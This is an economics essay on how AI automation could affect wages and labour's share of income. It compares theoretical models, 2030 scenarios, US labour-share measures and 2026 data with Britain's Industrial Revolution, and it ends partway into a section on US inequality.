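*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models where wages would settle if AI could do all valuable work. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He assumes that the economy's computing power keeps growing and that the amount of computing needed to do any kind of work eventually stops falling. The wage for a skill then ends up at or below the value of the computing needed to do the same work. The cook's wage in the comparative-advantage example has the same limit, measured in AI-hours instead of units of computing. If an hour of a nurse's work takes 20 units, each of which could produce $2 worth of goods elsewhere, the nurse's wage would be at most $40 an hour.

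Wages don't fall to zero in this model, since computing power always has another use. But they stop growing with the economy. If computing power grows a thousandfold, output grows roughly a thousandfold and the nurse still earns about $40. The labour share therefore falls toward zero. (The 10¹⁸ operations a second that Fortune gave as the total for all human brains is Restrepo's upper estimate for a single brain.)

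Better software wouldn't necessarily make people poorer. If every kind of work took half as much computing, each unit of computing would produce twice as much, so the nurse would still earn $40. The nurse would earn less if AI became more efficient at nursing but not at other work.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, by the same reasoning as in the town example. A small part of the workforce could move to a zone without AI and produce what it used to. If those workers would earn more there than outside, the economy would not be using its workers in the best way, and competition rules that out. He notes that the proof fails if production also needs another scarce input, such as land or energy, because the AI economy could outbid the zone for it, as the AI-run farm outbid the tenant family. He thinks the damage would be limited because AI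 would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. This argument is more convincing for energy than for land near where people already live.

The transition could be smooth or abrupt. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each kind of work only when they can afford the chips, and total wages rise steadily. If chips are plentiful but good software is scarce, firms automate each task as soon as the software can do it. Workers whose skills are still hard to copy earn very high pay for a while. When software can do the last of their tasks, their pay drops at once to the cost of the computing that could replace them. High rents for old AI chips suggest that computing is scarce for now, but this may not last because companies are spending heavily on data centres.

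### Land and the cost of food

Matthew Barnett has the gloomiest view of wages. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research group Epoch AI, adds land to the usual formula for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Here W is land, or any other essential input that investment can't increase, and a, b and c add up to 1. If AI can replace people in every task, deploying it is like adding workers. With a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and c = 0.2, if the number of workers, human and artificial, and the amount of equipment both rise tenfold, output rises to only 6.3 times its original level, because the amount of land stays the same. Each worker's pay falls by 37 percent. To prevent that, technology would have to make the economy 58 percent more productive.

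How far pay falls depends on how much land matters. If c were 0.05, a tenfold expansion would lower pay by only 11 percent. In the short run, a shortage of ordinary equipment could lower pay more. If the workforce grew tenfold while factories, roads and railways stayed the same, pay would fall by 68 percent under the first set of numbers. Barnett points out that the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking.

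Barnett thinks technology could improve fast enough to raise wages for many years after AGI, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, the shortage of land would push wages down, as it did for most of history before the Industrial Revolution. Back then wages had a floor, because when pay fell too low people starved, and the survivors' work became more valuable. AI systems that needed less energy than a human body could push wages below that floor.

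He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He presents these as guesses, and they don't come from the formula. An argument about land and the limits of technology gives little support to the 20-year forecast, because those constraints would take much longer to matter. A shortage of factories and power stations could more plausibly push wages that low within 20 years, but AI would also help to build them.

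Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that pay could collapse while most people became much better off, because they would also have income from investments and other sources. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work and so has an interest in the outcome. The quarter of Americans with no net wealth would not benefit unless they received transfers.

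### Three scenarios for 2030

The paper by Korinek and colleagues, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, uses the task model to compare forecasts for the United States. In the model, AI can do only cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers. Anyone can build a scenario by choosing how many tasks AI affects, how often people use it for them, how much cheaper it makes each one, how much it does without a person, and how many new tasks it creates. Displaced workers have to look for jobs elsewhere, and moving to another kind of occupation is harder than finding a similar job.

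All three scenarios start in mid-2026, with AI's share of the economy's tasks put at a little over 1 percent. The values for 2030 are assumptions, with no probabilities attached.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of those done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
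| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Office and professional wages | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, office and professional workers would earn slightly less in 2030 than in mid-2026. Other workers would gain because their labour would become scarce in a richer economy. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the example of construction. If AI speeds up building design and permitting, more projects go ahead and more builders are needed.

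The 9.7 percent rise in the average wage is misleading, because it covers only people who have jobs. With so many more people unemployed, total labour income barely changes.

The fall in office wages also depends on how quickly employers cut pay. If wages adjusted at once, office and professional pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI, and total unemployment would be only 3.1 percent. If wages hardly moved, office and professional pay would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of these workers would be unemployed. The authors chose a speed of adjustment between these two cases and say there is no agreed figure.

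The average wage depends most on how much new capital investors supply when the rental price of capital rises. In the main results, a 1 percent rise in that price increases the capital stock by 3 percent. Other runs of the extreme scenario use different values for this increase.

| Increase in capital for each 1% rise in its price | GDP | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
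| 3% | +32.4% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

So the same AI could lower the average wage by 9 percent or raise it by 30, depending on how fast people can build data centres and power stations and how willing savers are to pay for them. Caselli and Manning's argument describes the case in the bottom row. Five years of saving at historical rates would suggest less than 3 percent, but the paper uses that figure because investors around the world finance AI computing and companies can build it within a year or two. The paper also says that its model doesn't link the return on capital to economic growth, and that doing so could raise the return substantially. By the paper's own calculation, a higher return would leave less for wages.

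Workers do worst under so-so automation. If AI spreads as in the substantial scenario but does nearly all its work without people and creates no new tasks, and capital arrives slowly, GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP.

### What the scenarios leave out

The model has no robots that can do physical work, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. The 34 percent gain for builders, nurses' aides and other workers depends on leaving such robots out. In his Bank of England keynote, Korinek himself expects robots that can copy themselves to reduce the value of physical labour soon after AI does the same to cognitive labour. If he is right, a laid-off accountant who retrains as an electrician might benefit for only a few years.

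The scenarios also leave out government responses, such as payments to people who lose their jobs or limits on how fast firms could replace them. The model doesn't include the recession that could follow if many people lost their income at once and cut their spending. Any of these would change the results.

In the model, workers within each group are identical, so a displaced office worker who finds another kind of job immediately earns the same as everyone else there. In practice, people who change occupation often take a large pay cut, so the model understates what individuals lose. According to Anthropic, some of the economists who reviewed a draft doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Others thought that the modest scenario was too cautious, or that the paper underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. Anthropic sells the technology,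 but the scenarios do not simply make AI look good, since the one in which AI succeeds most also has the highest unemployment.

Which workers gain most depends on how a model groups them. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* divides workers into those AI can replace, engineers who build it, and those who use it, such as doctors and teachers. The engineers' pay rises faster than GDP, and the doctors' and teachers' pay rises in line with it. The pay gap between engineers and replaceable workers depends on how productive AI is, not on how many people are in each group, so retraining a customer service worker as an engineer would help that person without narrowing the gap for the workers who remain replaceable.

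### What would reveal which model is right

Whether pay keeps up with economic growth depends on whether people remain scarce. Korinek points out that they were not scarce before the Industrial Revolution, when land limited production. Whether average pay falls below today's level depends instead on the cost of what people work with. In Restrepo's model, where computing is the only other scarce input, total wages cannot fall. They can fall if land is also scarce or if capital accumulates slowly.

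Prices should therefore be the earliest warning sign. If the return on capital rises and stays high, and land and electricity become more expensive relative to wages, owners are taking gains that would otherwise reach workers. In the main scenarios, the return after wear and tear is 6.5 percent a year without AI. By 2030 it is 7.0 percent in the substantial scenario and 8.3 percent in the extreme one, or 10.3 percent if capital is slow to arrive. The rise in the substantial scenario would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in interest rates.

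Relative pay would be easier to interpret. By 2030 the wages of manual and care workers rise about 50 percent relative to office wages in the extreme scenario, 6 percent in the substantial one and less than 1 percent in the modest one. Surveys can also track how many tasks firms hand to AI, how much they save on each, and how long displaced workers take to find jobs. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so small changes before then would not rule out the extreme one.

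The first sign of full automation would be in the price of renting a robot that can do a builder's or a carer's job. Once robots were plentiful, that price would limit what builders and carers could earn. The labour share, meaning the share of national income that goes to workers, is a weaker guide to pay, because in the extreme scenario it falls whether the average wage drops by 9 percent or rises by 30 percent.

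## What the labour-share record shows

American workers receive a smaller share of what businesses produce than at any time since records began in 1947. In the most widely quoted series, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), their share was 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*). The BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, just below the 52.8 percent of the quarter before and more than a sixth lower than in 2000.

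Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose 2.4 percent and real hourly pay, including benefits, rose 0.7 percent. Profit per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose 18.7 percent.

### Why published figures run from 50 to 68 percent

Newspapers reported in December 2026 that American workers were getting less than half of the country's income, while most economic models of AI start from a labour share of about 60 percent. Both figures can be right because they are shares of different totals.

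The Main Street Independent (2026), in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, reports a Commerce Department figure for employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income earned in the country. *Workers' Share Of U.S. Income Hits 1929 Low* (Prior, 2026) uses the same measure, whose records go back to 1929. According to Fortune (2026), the share was 58 percent in 1980 and 51.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis uses a narrower denominator, and *The Micro-Aggregated Profit Share* (2023) applies that method to the years from 1970 to 2020. *Actually, the Labor Share Has Not Been Declining* (2024), from CEPR, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, counts only corporations and subtracts depreciation, the value that buildings and machines lose each year.

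| Measure | Workers' income | Divided by | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | Pay and benefits, plus an estimate for the self-employed | Output of non-farm businesses | 63.9% (2000) | 52.7% (2026) |
| Commerce Department | Employees' pay and benefits | All domestic income | 58% (1980) | 49.6% (2026) |
| Karabarbounis's method | Employees' pay and benefits | GDP without production taxes or self-employment income | 69% (1970) | 62% (2020) |
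| CEPR | Pay and benefits at corporations | Corporations' output after depreciation | 67.7% (1947) | 67.8% (2023) |

Employees' pay is the easy part of the labour share to measure, since payroll records cover roughly 97 percent of non-farm pay, according to the appendix to Karabarbounis's *Perspectives on the Labor Share*. It is harder to decide how to treat people who aren't employees and income that isn't pay.

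Suppose a country's income is 100. Employees receive 52, the self-employed 7, and the government 7 in sales taxes, tariffs and other taxes on production. The Commerce Department's method puts the labour share at 52 percent. Karabarbounis leaves out self-employment income and the taxes, which reduces the total to 86 and raises the labour share to 60 percent. This method assumes that self-employed people's income divides between work and capital in the same proportion as everyone else's. Models that split all income between labour and capital also leave out these taxes and self-employment, so their 60 percent corresponds to Karabarbounis's figure.

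The BLS series covers only non-farm businesses, which produced about 76 percent of GDP in 2025. Excluding government lowers the labour share, because government output consists mostly of employees' pay. Excluding owner-occupied housing raises it, because that housing generates a lot of income on paper and almost no pay.

Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030 cuts workers' share by a quarter in about four years, to 45.2 percent. The BLS series has fallen by a little over a sixth in 26 years, to 52.7 percent. Comparing only the two levels could wrongly suggest that the United States is already halfway to the scenario.

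### Owners who work, machines that wear out

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has to estimate how much of a self-employed person's income is pay, and its September release explains that it assumes they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. If employees in a sector earn $50 an hour, a self-employed accountant in that sector who works 2,000 hours and makes $180,000 is counted as having $100,000 of labour income and $80,000 of capital income. A self-employed gardener in that sector who works the same hours and makes $30,000 is also counted as having $100,000 of labour income, and therefore minus $70,000 of capital income. *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023) argues that the bureau's series probably understates the fall in the labour share, partly because it includes the self-employed and partly because estimates of labour income in some service industries are doubtful.

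American tax law has the opposite effect. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein describes work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on business owners who changed their firms' legal form to pay less tax. A doctor who owns a clinic and takes $400,000 in salary can instead take $150,000 in salary and $250,000 in profit. The work and total income are the same, but recorded labour income falls by $250,000. Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share to this relabelling. If that proportion held for the BLS series, about seven of the 11 points lost since 2000 would remain unexplained.

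CEPR objects that gross output includes depreciation, which is nobody's income. If output is 100, pay is 60 and equipment loses 10 in value, workers get 60 of the remaining 90, or 67 percent. If the firm switches to equipment that loses 16 a year and pay falls to 56, workers still get 67 percent of what remains, though their share of gross output has fallen by four points. Owners' income also falls, from 30 to 28. The difference between gross and net shares matters more as firms spend more on AI chips.

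But depreciation cannot account for the whole change. US corporate profits, which are calculated after subtracting depreciation, rose from 6 percent of domestic income in 1980 to nearly 12 percent in late 2025. CEPR's comparison also ends in 2023, before the latest drop, and uses only two years from a series that fluctuated between them.

Software has a similar effect. A company that sells $100 of services might pay $80 in wages, including $20 to programmers who write software for the company's own use. If statisticians treat the programmers as a running cost, output is $100 and the labour share is 80 percent. If they treat the software as an investment, it adds $20 to output and the labour share is 67 percent. American statisticians have treated software as an investment since 1999 and research since 2013. As firms put more effort into software, brands and research, the measured share falls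 even if nobody's pay changes. This part of the decline is still real, because the assets belong to the firms' owners.

The most public argument has been about housing. In *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (2026), Trelysa Long of ITIF points out that rental income grew 92 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew 68 percent. Much of that rental income is the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. This is a fair criticism of the Commerce Department's measure, but it does not apply to the BLS series, which excludes homeowners' rent and has still fallen a long way.

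Long also argues that shareholders have gained less than it seems. After-tax profits grew 113 percent, but dividends and interest grew only 52 percent, because companies kept more of their earnings to reinvest. Retained earnings still belong to shareholders, who benefit through higher share prices. Long quotes figures of 12.4 percent of GDP for after-tax profits and 41.2 percent for wages, or about 30 cents of profit per dollar of wages. The growth rates of profits and wages imply that this ratio was about 24 cents per dollar in 2015.

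### What happened to pay

People who trust markets and people who expect owners to take the gains can both find support in the same BLS tables. Between 2017 and the middle of 2026, output per hour in American business rose 20 percent and real hourly pay rose 9.5 percent, or about 1 percent a year. Pay rose while labour's share fell, as those who trust markets say can happen. But workers would have earned about 7 percent more if their share had stayed at its 2017 level and output had been the same. Autor and Kausik would dispute the assumption about output, since they think the falling share itself helped to raise pay.

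The rest of the gap between pay and output comes from prices. What workers buy rose in price faster than what businesses sell.

These figures are averages, and Bernstein notes that the labour share could rise just because the highest earners were doing better. Workers in the middle have done worse than the average for decades. Bernstein also quotes the journalist Greg Ip, who calculated that real hourly wages had risen 3 percent since the end of 2019 while profits had risen 50 percent.

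The record poses a different problem for people who want governments to share the gains deliberately. The US labour share fell while the country had Social Security, unemployment insurance and Medicaid. Transfers can make up for low pay, but they were not designed to keep the labour share up and have not done so.

### Other rich countries

Labour's share of income has fallen in most large economies since the 1980s, according to *Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* (2025). *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2024) documents a continuing fall in the United States, other countries and various industries, and finds that the American share in 2022 was the lowest since the Great Depression. The pattern is less uniform among the richest countries. In Autor and Kausik's data, the share rose slightly in Japan and Europe after 1995.

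*The Race between Technology and Woman* (2020) examines how workers' shares of income changed in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, between 1980 and 2005. Skilled workers' share rose, unskilled women's share fell slightly, and unskilled men accounted for almost all of the decline.

Danish and American firms could buy the same computers and robots, so if technology alone had driven the labour share down, it should have fallen in both countries. Part of the American decline must therefore come from something more particular to the United States, such as its tax law, its labour law or the size of its largest companies.

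### The causes that economists propose

The business cycle cannot explain most of the decline in the labour share. Conversable Economist (2024), an economics blog, describes a drop in the early 1980s with a partial recovery later in the decade, and another in the early 1990s with a strong recovery by 2000. When the share fell again in the early 2000s, the blog's author expected another recovery. Instead, the share stayed low, averaging about 57 percent over the 15 years to 2024, compared with 64 percent before.

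It may explain much of what happened in 2026. The labour share rises when hourly pay grows faster than output per hour and selling prices combined, and falls when it grows more slowly. The BLS figures for American business allow this comparison year by year.

| Change on a year earlier | 2024 | 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay and benefits | +5.4% | +4.5% | +3.5% |
| Output per hour | +3.0% | +2.2% | +2.1% |
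| Selling prices | +2.0% | +2.4% | +4.7% |
| Labour share (approximate) | +0.4% | −0.2% | −3.3% |

A 3.3 percent fall lowers a labour share of 54.6 percent to 52.8 percent. Output per hour grew no faster than in the year before. Businesses raised prices during a period of oil-driven inflation, and pay did not keep up. Some of the fall could reverse when workers renegotiate their pay.

*Automation.* Ordinary investment in machines is a poor explanation by itself for a fall in workers' share of income, since more capital per worker should raise that share unless machines easily replace people. To lower it, machines must have taken over tasks that people used to do. The OECD study supports this, finding that investment in computers and communications equipment significantly raised skilled workers' share of income and lowered unskilled workers' share. In Roytburg (2026), *‘I don’t think there’s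 a floor’*, Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes recent productivity growth partly to automation over the past decade, along with tighter cost control and capital spending.

*Market power.* If one firm pays 70 percent of its output to workers and another of the same size pays 30 percent, the average is 50. If the second firm grows to three times the size of the first, the average drops to 40, although neither firm has changed the share it pays. *Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* summarises research that found this pattern in manufacturing. The share at the typical firm rose by 3 percentage points while the share for the whole sector fell by 20, because output moved to firms that paid workers a small share of it. The summary also reports that average mark-ups, the amount by which prices exceed the cost of making one more unit,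 rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016.

*The Micro-Aggregated Profit Share*, in contrast, separates the normal return on capital from the extra profit that a firm can make when it faces little competition, and finds that extra profit stayed at around 18 percent of GDP from 1970 to 2020. By its estimate, most of the income share that workers lost went to the normal return on capital. Which view is right depends on the return that investors required, which nobody can observe. The doubling of corporate profits since 1980 does not settle the dispute, because interest rates were very high in 1980 and lenders then received more of the income that shareholders now keep.

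There is better evidence that output has shifted toward a few large firms than that those firms have gained power to charge more. The shift is also hard to separate from automation, since the firms that grew may have done so because they automated well.

Globalisation can lower a rich country's labour share even if no machine has replaced anybody, because companies send labour-intensive work abroad and keep the design and the software at home. The timing fits this explanation. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, dates the start of the American decline to 2001, the year China joined the World Trade Organization. But if globalisation were the only cause, the labour share should have risen in the countries that received the work, which is hard to reconcile with a decline across most large economies.

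*Weaker unions.* GDN Online lists the shrinking reach of organised labour among the main causes, and Bernstein has indirect evidence. Before 2000, low unemployment usually raised the labour share, since workers who could easily find another job could ask for more. Recently the share has fallen despite low unemployment, which suggests that workers gain less from a tight labour market than they used to. But American unions had been losing members for decades before 2001, so their decline cannot by itself explain why the share started to fall when it did.

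No single cause explains both the timing of the fall in labour's share and the differences between countries. Automation and the shift toward very large firms have the most direct evidence, and a sizeable part of the American fall comes from tax and accounting.

### How much AI could explain

Nearly all of these causes predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The labour share fell from about 64 percent to about 57 percent while few firms used generative AI, a drop of roughly seven of the 11 points. By the third quarter of 2025 it had fallen to 53.8 percent, according to Fortune (2026).

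The task model gives a rough ceiling on AI's direct effect since then. Korinek and colleagues put AI's share of the American economy's tasks at a little over 1 percent in mid-2026. If people had done all of those tasks before and all the income from them had gone to AI's owners, a labour share of 60 percent would have fallen by about 0.6 percentage points. People still take part in many of these tasks, so the true figure should be lower.

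AI could also have had indirect effects. Daco thinks it has so far mostly increased concentration, with a small group of firms taking the early profits. The technology boom of the 1990s began similarly, but cheaper software then spread through the economy and wages rose. Krugman argues that spending on data centres may also have crowded out investment that would have employed more people. Axios reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that some researchers think AI is already holding down pay.

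Some of the boom hardly appears in American output. Roytburg reports that net imports of the large computers used for AI rose from about $50 billion a year through 2023 to an annual rate of $450 billion in 2026. The price of an imported server is added to GDP as investment and subtracted as an import, so the server contributes nothing to GDP until somebody uses it to produce something.

### Jobs in 2026

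In a speech that July, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr found little sign that AI had displaced workers across the economy (Barr, 2026). He relied on a working paper by Salomé Baslandze and colleagues, which uses evidence from corporate executives, and a Federal Reserve note by Jessica Liu and Douglas Webber on job advertisements at firms that adopt AI. Executives know whom they have dismissed but are less likely to track the people they would otherwise have hired, so a fall in hiring should show up sooner in job advertisements.

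Barr did see some evidence that AI had made it harder for young people to enter certain occupations. He cited a March 2026 study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, published by Anthropic. Because Anthropic sells AI, it has reasons both to understate job losses and to exaggerate what its products can do, so it is hard to say which way its interest would bias the result.

Experiments show how the pressure on young workers could arise. In one that Barr described, university-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first without AI and then with it. AI cut the average time by 40 percent and improved quality by 18 percent, and those who had done worst without it improved most. That should help weak writers who have jobs. But at that speed a person can write 67 percent more reports in a day, so the firm needs fewer hours of work unless clients want that many more. An employer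 can adjust most easily by not replacing people who leave.

The American labour market in late 2026 is consistent with that, and also with other explanations. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November and employers cut 6,000 jobs, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). That job loss is far too small to distinguish from no change. Hours worked in non-farm business grew 0.2 percent over the year to the third quarter, while output grew 2.6 percent. Hiring was already weak in 2025. In a February speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) said that job creation had been near zero that year and that the labour force had hardly grown. With few new people looking for work, unemployment can stay low even when firms stop hiring.

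High interest rates, uncertainty about government policy and firms cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic could all produce the same pattern.

Employers have blamed AI for relatively few layoffs. Goldman Sachs found 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centres had added 319,000 jobs above trend. Neither figure is a good measure of AI's effect, because some companies may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, others may prefer not to mention it, and the construction jobs are temporary.

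### Telling AI apart from the older trend

Output per hour is the obvious place to look for AI's effects, and the third quarter of 2026 gave some support to people who expect a break from the past trend. Productivity in non-farm business grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020. At non-financial corporations it was 5.0 percent higher than a year earlier, while manufacturing productivity fell slightly. AI would produce gains outside manufacturing at this stage, when it can do office work but little physical work. But a single quarter is weak evidence. The BLS first estimated the quarter's non-farm growth at 3.6 percent, and average growth since the end of 2019, at 2.3 percent a year, is almost the same as the average since 1947.

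Fast productivity growth alone would not show that AI is pushing the labour share down, because ordinary automation also raises output per hour and lowers workers' share. AI and ordinary automation differ in whose work they replace. Between 1980 and 2005, computers moved income from unskilled workers, mostly men, to skilled ones. AI has advanced furthest in programming, writing and analysis, which graduates do. If AI starts to push the labour share down, the share of national income paid to graduates should fall, and output per hour should grow faster in the industries that use AI most. Neither ordinary automation nor an oil shock would produce that combination.

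The comparison is clearest within a single firm. High interest rates or a general hiring freeze would affect both a company's junior programmers and its junior maintenance staff, so if hiring fell only for the programmers, year after year, AI would be the more likely cause. This might not show up in the national labour share, which would not change if electricians gained the income that programmers lost.

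## Did past growth reach the poorest?

People who trust markets to spread the gains from AI can point to two centuries in which market economies grew and most people in them became far richer. But there were also long periods when output grew and the poorest gained little. Economists have argued most about two of these, Britain in the Industrial Revolution and the United States since 1980. Many poor countries did better after the Second World War, but they grew by selling the work of low-paid people, which AI may take over.

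### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English industrialists who grew rich while their workers stayed poor. According to *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009), which names the period after him, output per worker rose 46 percent from 1780 to 1840, while the real wage rose 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900 output per worker rose 90 percent and the real wage rose 123 percent, closing most of the gap.

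The worst years were 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew 0.63 percent a year but the real wage did not grow. Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have been 45 when wages in general began to rise.

Allen calculates profits as what remains of national income after wages and rents. By his estimates, the profit share doubled from about 20 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 40 percent in the mid-nineteenth, while workers' share fell from about 60 percent to about half. Other economists dispute the wage and output figures, and because profits are the remainder, any error in those figures also makes the profit estimate wrong.

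### How much did British wages rise?

Older estimates of yearly income multiply a day's wage by an assumed 250 working days. For *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2018) instead collected 6,800 payments to workers on yearly contracts and added the value of the board and lodging that many of them received. Yearly incomes rose faster than daily wages, which suggests that people were working more days. They estimate that the working year grew from fewer than 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. A labourer who works 300 days a year instead of 250 at the same daily pay earns 20 percent more but also works 20 percent more, so any gain in living standards is doubtful.

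The economist Gregory Clark is even more optimistic, because he thinks prices rose less than others believe. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) compares the main estimates.

| Source of the estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

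Output per worker rose 38 percent over those years, according to the newest data. Clark's figures show no pause, and the figures from yearly contracts show hardly any. Allen replies that Clark's price index is better than Feinstein's in some parts and worse in others, and that even Clark's index shows a pause, though a milder one. He also objects that Clark's estimate of slow output growth relies on rents from new leases, which overstate the average rent when prices are rising, as they were during the Napoleonic Wars.

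Crafts keeps Allen's wage data but changes the output data, and the gap between growth in output per worker and growth in real wages shrinks. By 1840 output per worker was 44 percent higher than in 1770 and real wages were 27 percent higher. By 1850 the figures were 54 and 49 percent.

He also argues that workers' share of income did not fall. That share depends on pay relative to the prices of what businesses sold, which, as in the recent American figures, moved differently from the prices of what workers bought. Between 1800 and 1840, pay rose 34 percent relative to the prices of what businesses sold, while output per worker rose 26 percent, so workers' share rose from 55.8 to 59.2 percent. Relative to the prices of what workers bought, pay rose only 16 percent. Much of the difference came from cotton cloth, which became very cheap and which Britain exported in huge quantities, so foreign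 buyers received part of the gain. On these figures, profits grew at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 22 percent of national income in 1770 to 8.5 percent in 1860.

Whoever is right about owners, ordinary people waited a long time for large gains. On Crafts's figures, a worker's pay in 1820 bought only 12 percent more than it had 50 years earlier. He blames slow growth, since output per worker had risen only 16 percent. Steam power added about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and had its largest effect in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, nearly 100 years after James Watt's patent. Crafts adds that in earlier centuries, such fast population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter. He therefore warns against treating the period as a precedent for a technology that raises productivity quickly at workers' expense.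 This is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the slow wage growth, but no reason to expect it to do better, because the period contains no fast, economy-wide automation.

### The handloom weavers

The average also doesn't show what happened to the workers whom machines replaced. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 by about 1795. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) says that mechanization did little lasting harm to spinners, because cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers, and many former spinners took up the handloom and earned well.

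After the power loom arrived, weavers' weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while factory workers in the cotton industry earned about 120 throughout. The food a weaver's weekly earnings could buy fell by nearly two-thirds from around 1800 to around 1820, according to evidence a parliamentary committee collected in 1835. Weavers seeking help from Parliament had reason to exaggerate, but wage records and hostile witnesses confirm the steep fall.

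The harm to handloom weavers showed up as lower pay rather than unemployment. Their number rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 while their pay fell, because the new weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people and other industries were not hiring enough. Spinners had been able to move into weaving, which people still did by hand, but when machines took over weaving too, there was no comparable job to move to. Whether office workers who retrain for manual trades end up like the spinners or the weavers depends on how soon robots become good at physical work.

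The episode changed the mind of David Ricardo, whose theory of comparative advantage supports the most optimistic claims about jobs. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his main work saying that his opinion had changed considerably.

### What ended the pause

Allen thinks capital accumulation ended the period when wages lagged behind output per worker. Better technology made each worker more productive, which affected the economy much as a larger workforce would. Machines, housing and roads became scarce relative to this effective workforce, and the return on capital rose from about 10 percent to more than 20. Working families saved almost nothing, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so investment rose with profits, from about 6 percent of national income in 1760 to 11 percent in the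 1830s. Eventually the capital stock was growing as fast as the effective workforce, and wages began to rise with output per worker.

In the same model without population growth, the pause in wage growth disappears because there are fewer new workers to house and equip. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, and wages rose anyway because investment had caught up.

The model reproduces the timing of the pause, which counts in its favour because Allen set it up using the division of income in only two years, 1770 and 1860. But he assumed that workers' share fell between those years. If Crafts is right that it hardly changed, part of what the model explains did not happen.

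Acemoglu and Johnson credit the rise in wages to new kinds of work, especially in railways and heavy industry, along with wider voting rights and unions that could bargain over pay. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and Parliament did not give the vote to large numbers of urban working men until 1867. Unions gained secure legal status only in 1871. Real wages were already growing by 0.86 percent a year between 1830 and 1860, which suggests that politics did not start the rise. Politics could help explain why wages grew faster than output per worker between 1860 and 1900, by 1.61 percent a year against 1.03 percent. Pencavel (2024), in *An Analysis of the Changes in British Workers’ Real Wages*, finds that pay and productivity were linked over more than a century, but productivity growth alone explains little of the year-to-year variation in pay rises. Unions had more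 effect when their membership was growing.

The effects of capital and new jobs are hard to separate, because large investments such as railways also employed drivers, signalmen and clerks. Probably both helped end the pause, and institutions then helped workers keep up.

Both causes depended on people being needed to run machines. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2 around 1810, so factory owners who bought more machines had to hire people to run them. If AI could do all the work, owners would spend their extra savings on machines that competed with workers, and there would be no reason to expect a new pause to end by itself.

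### The poorer half in the United States

Economists disagree about how much the incomes of poorer Americans have grown since 1980, even though they start from the same tax returns. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman combined tax records with surveys and national accounts and found that the average pre-tax income of adults in the poorer half had stagnated since 1980 (*Economists report surging income inequality in United States*, 2016).

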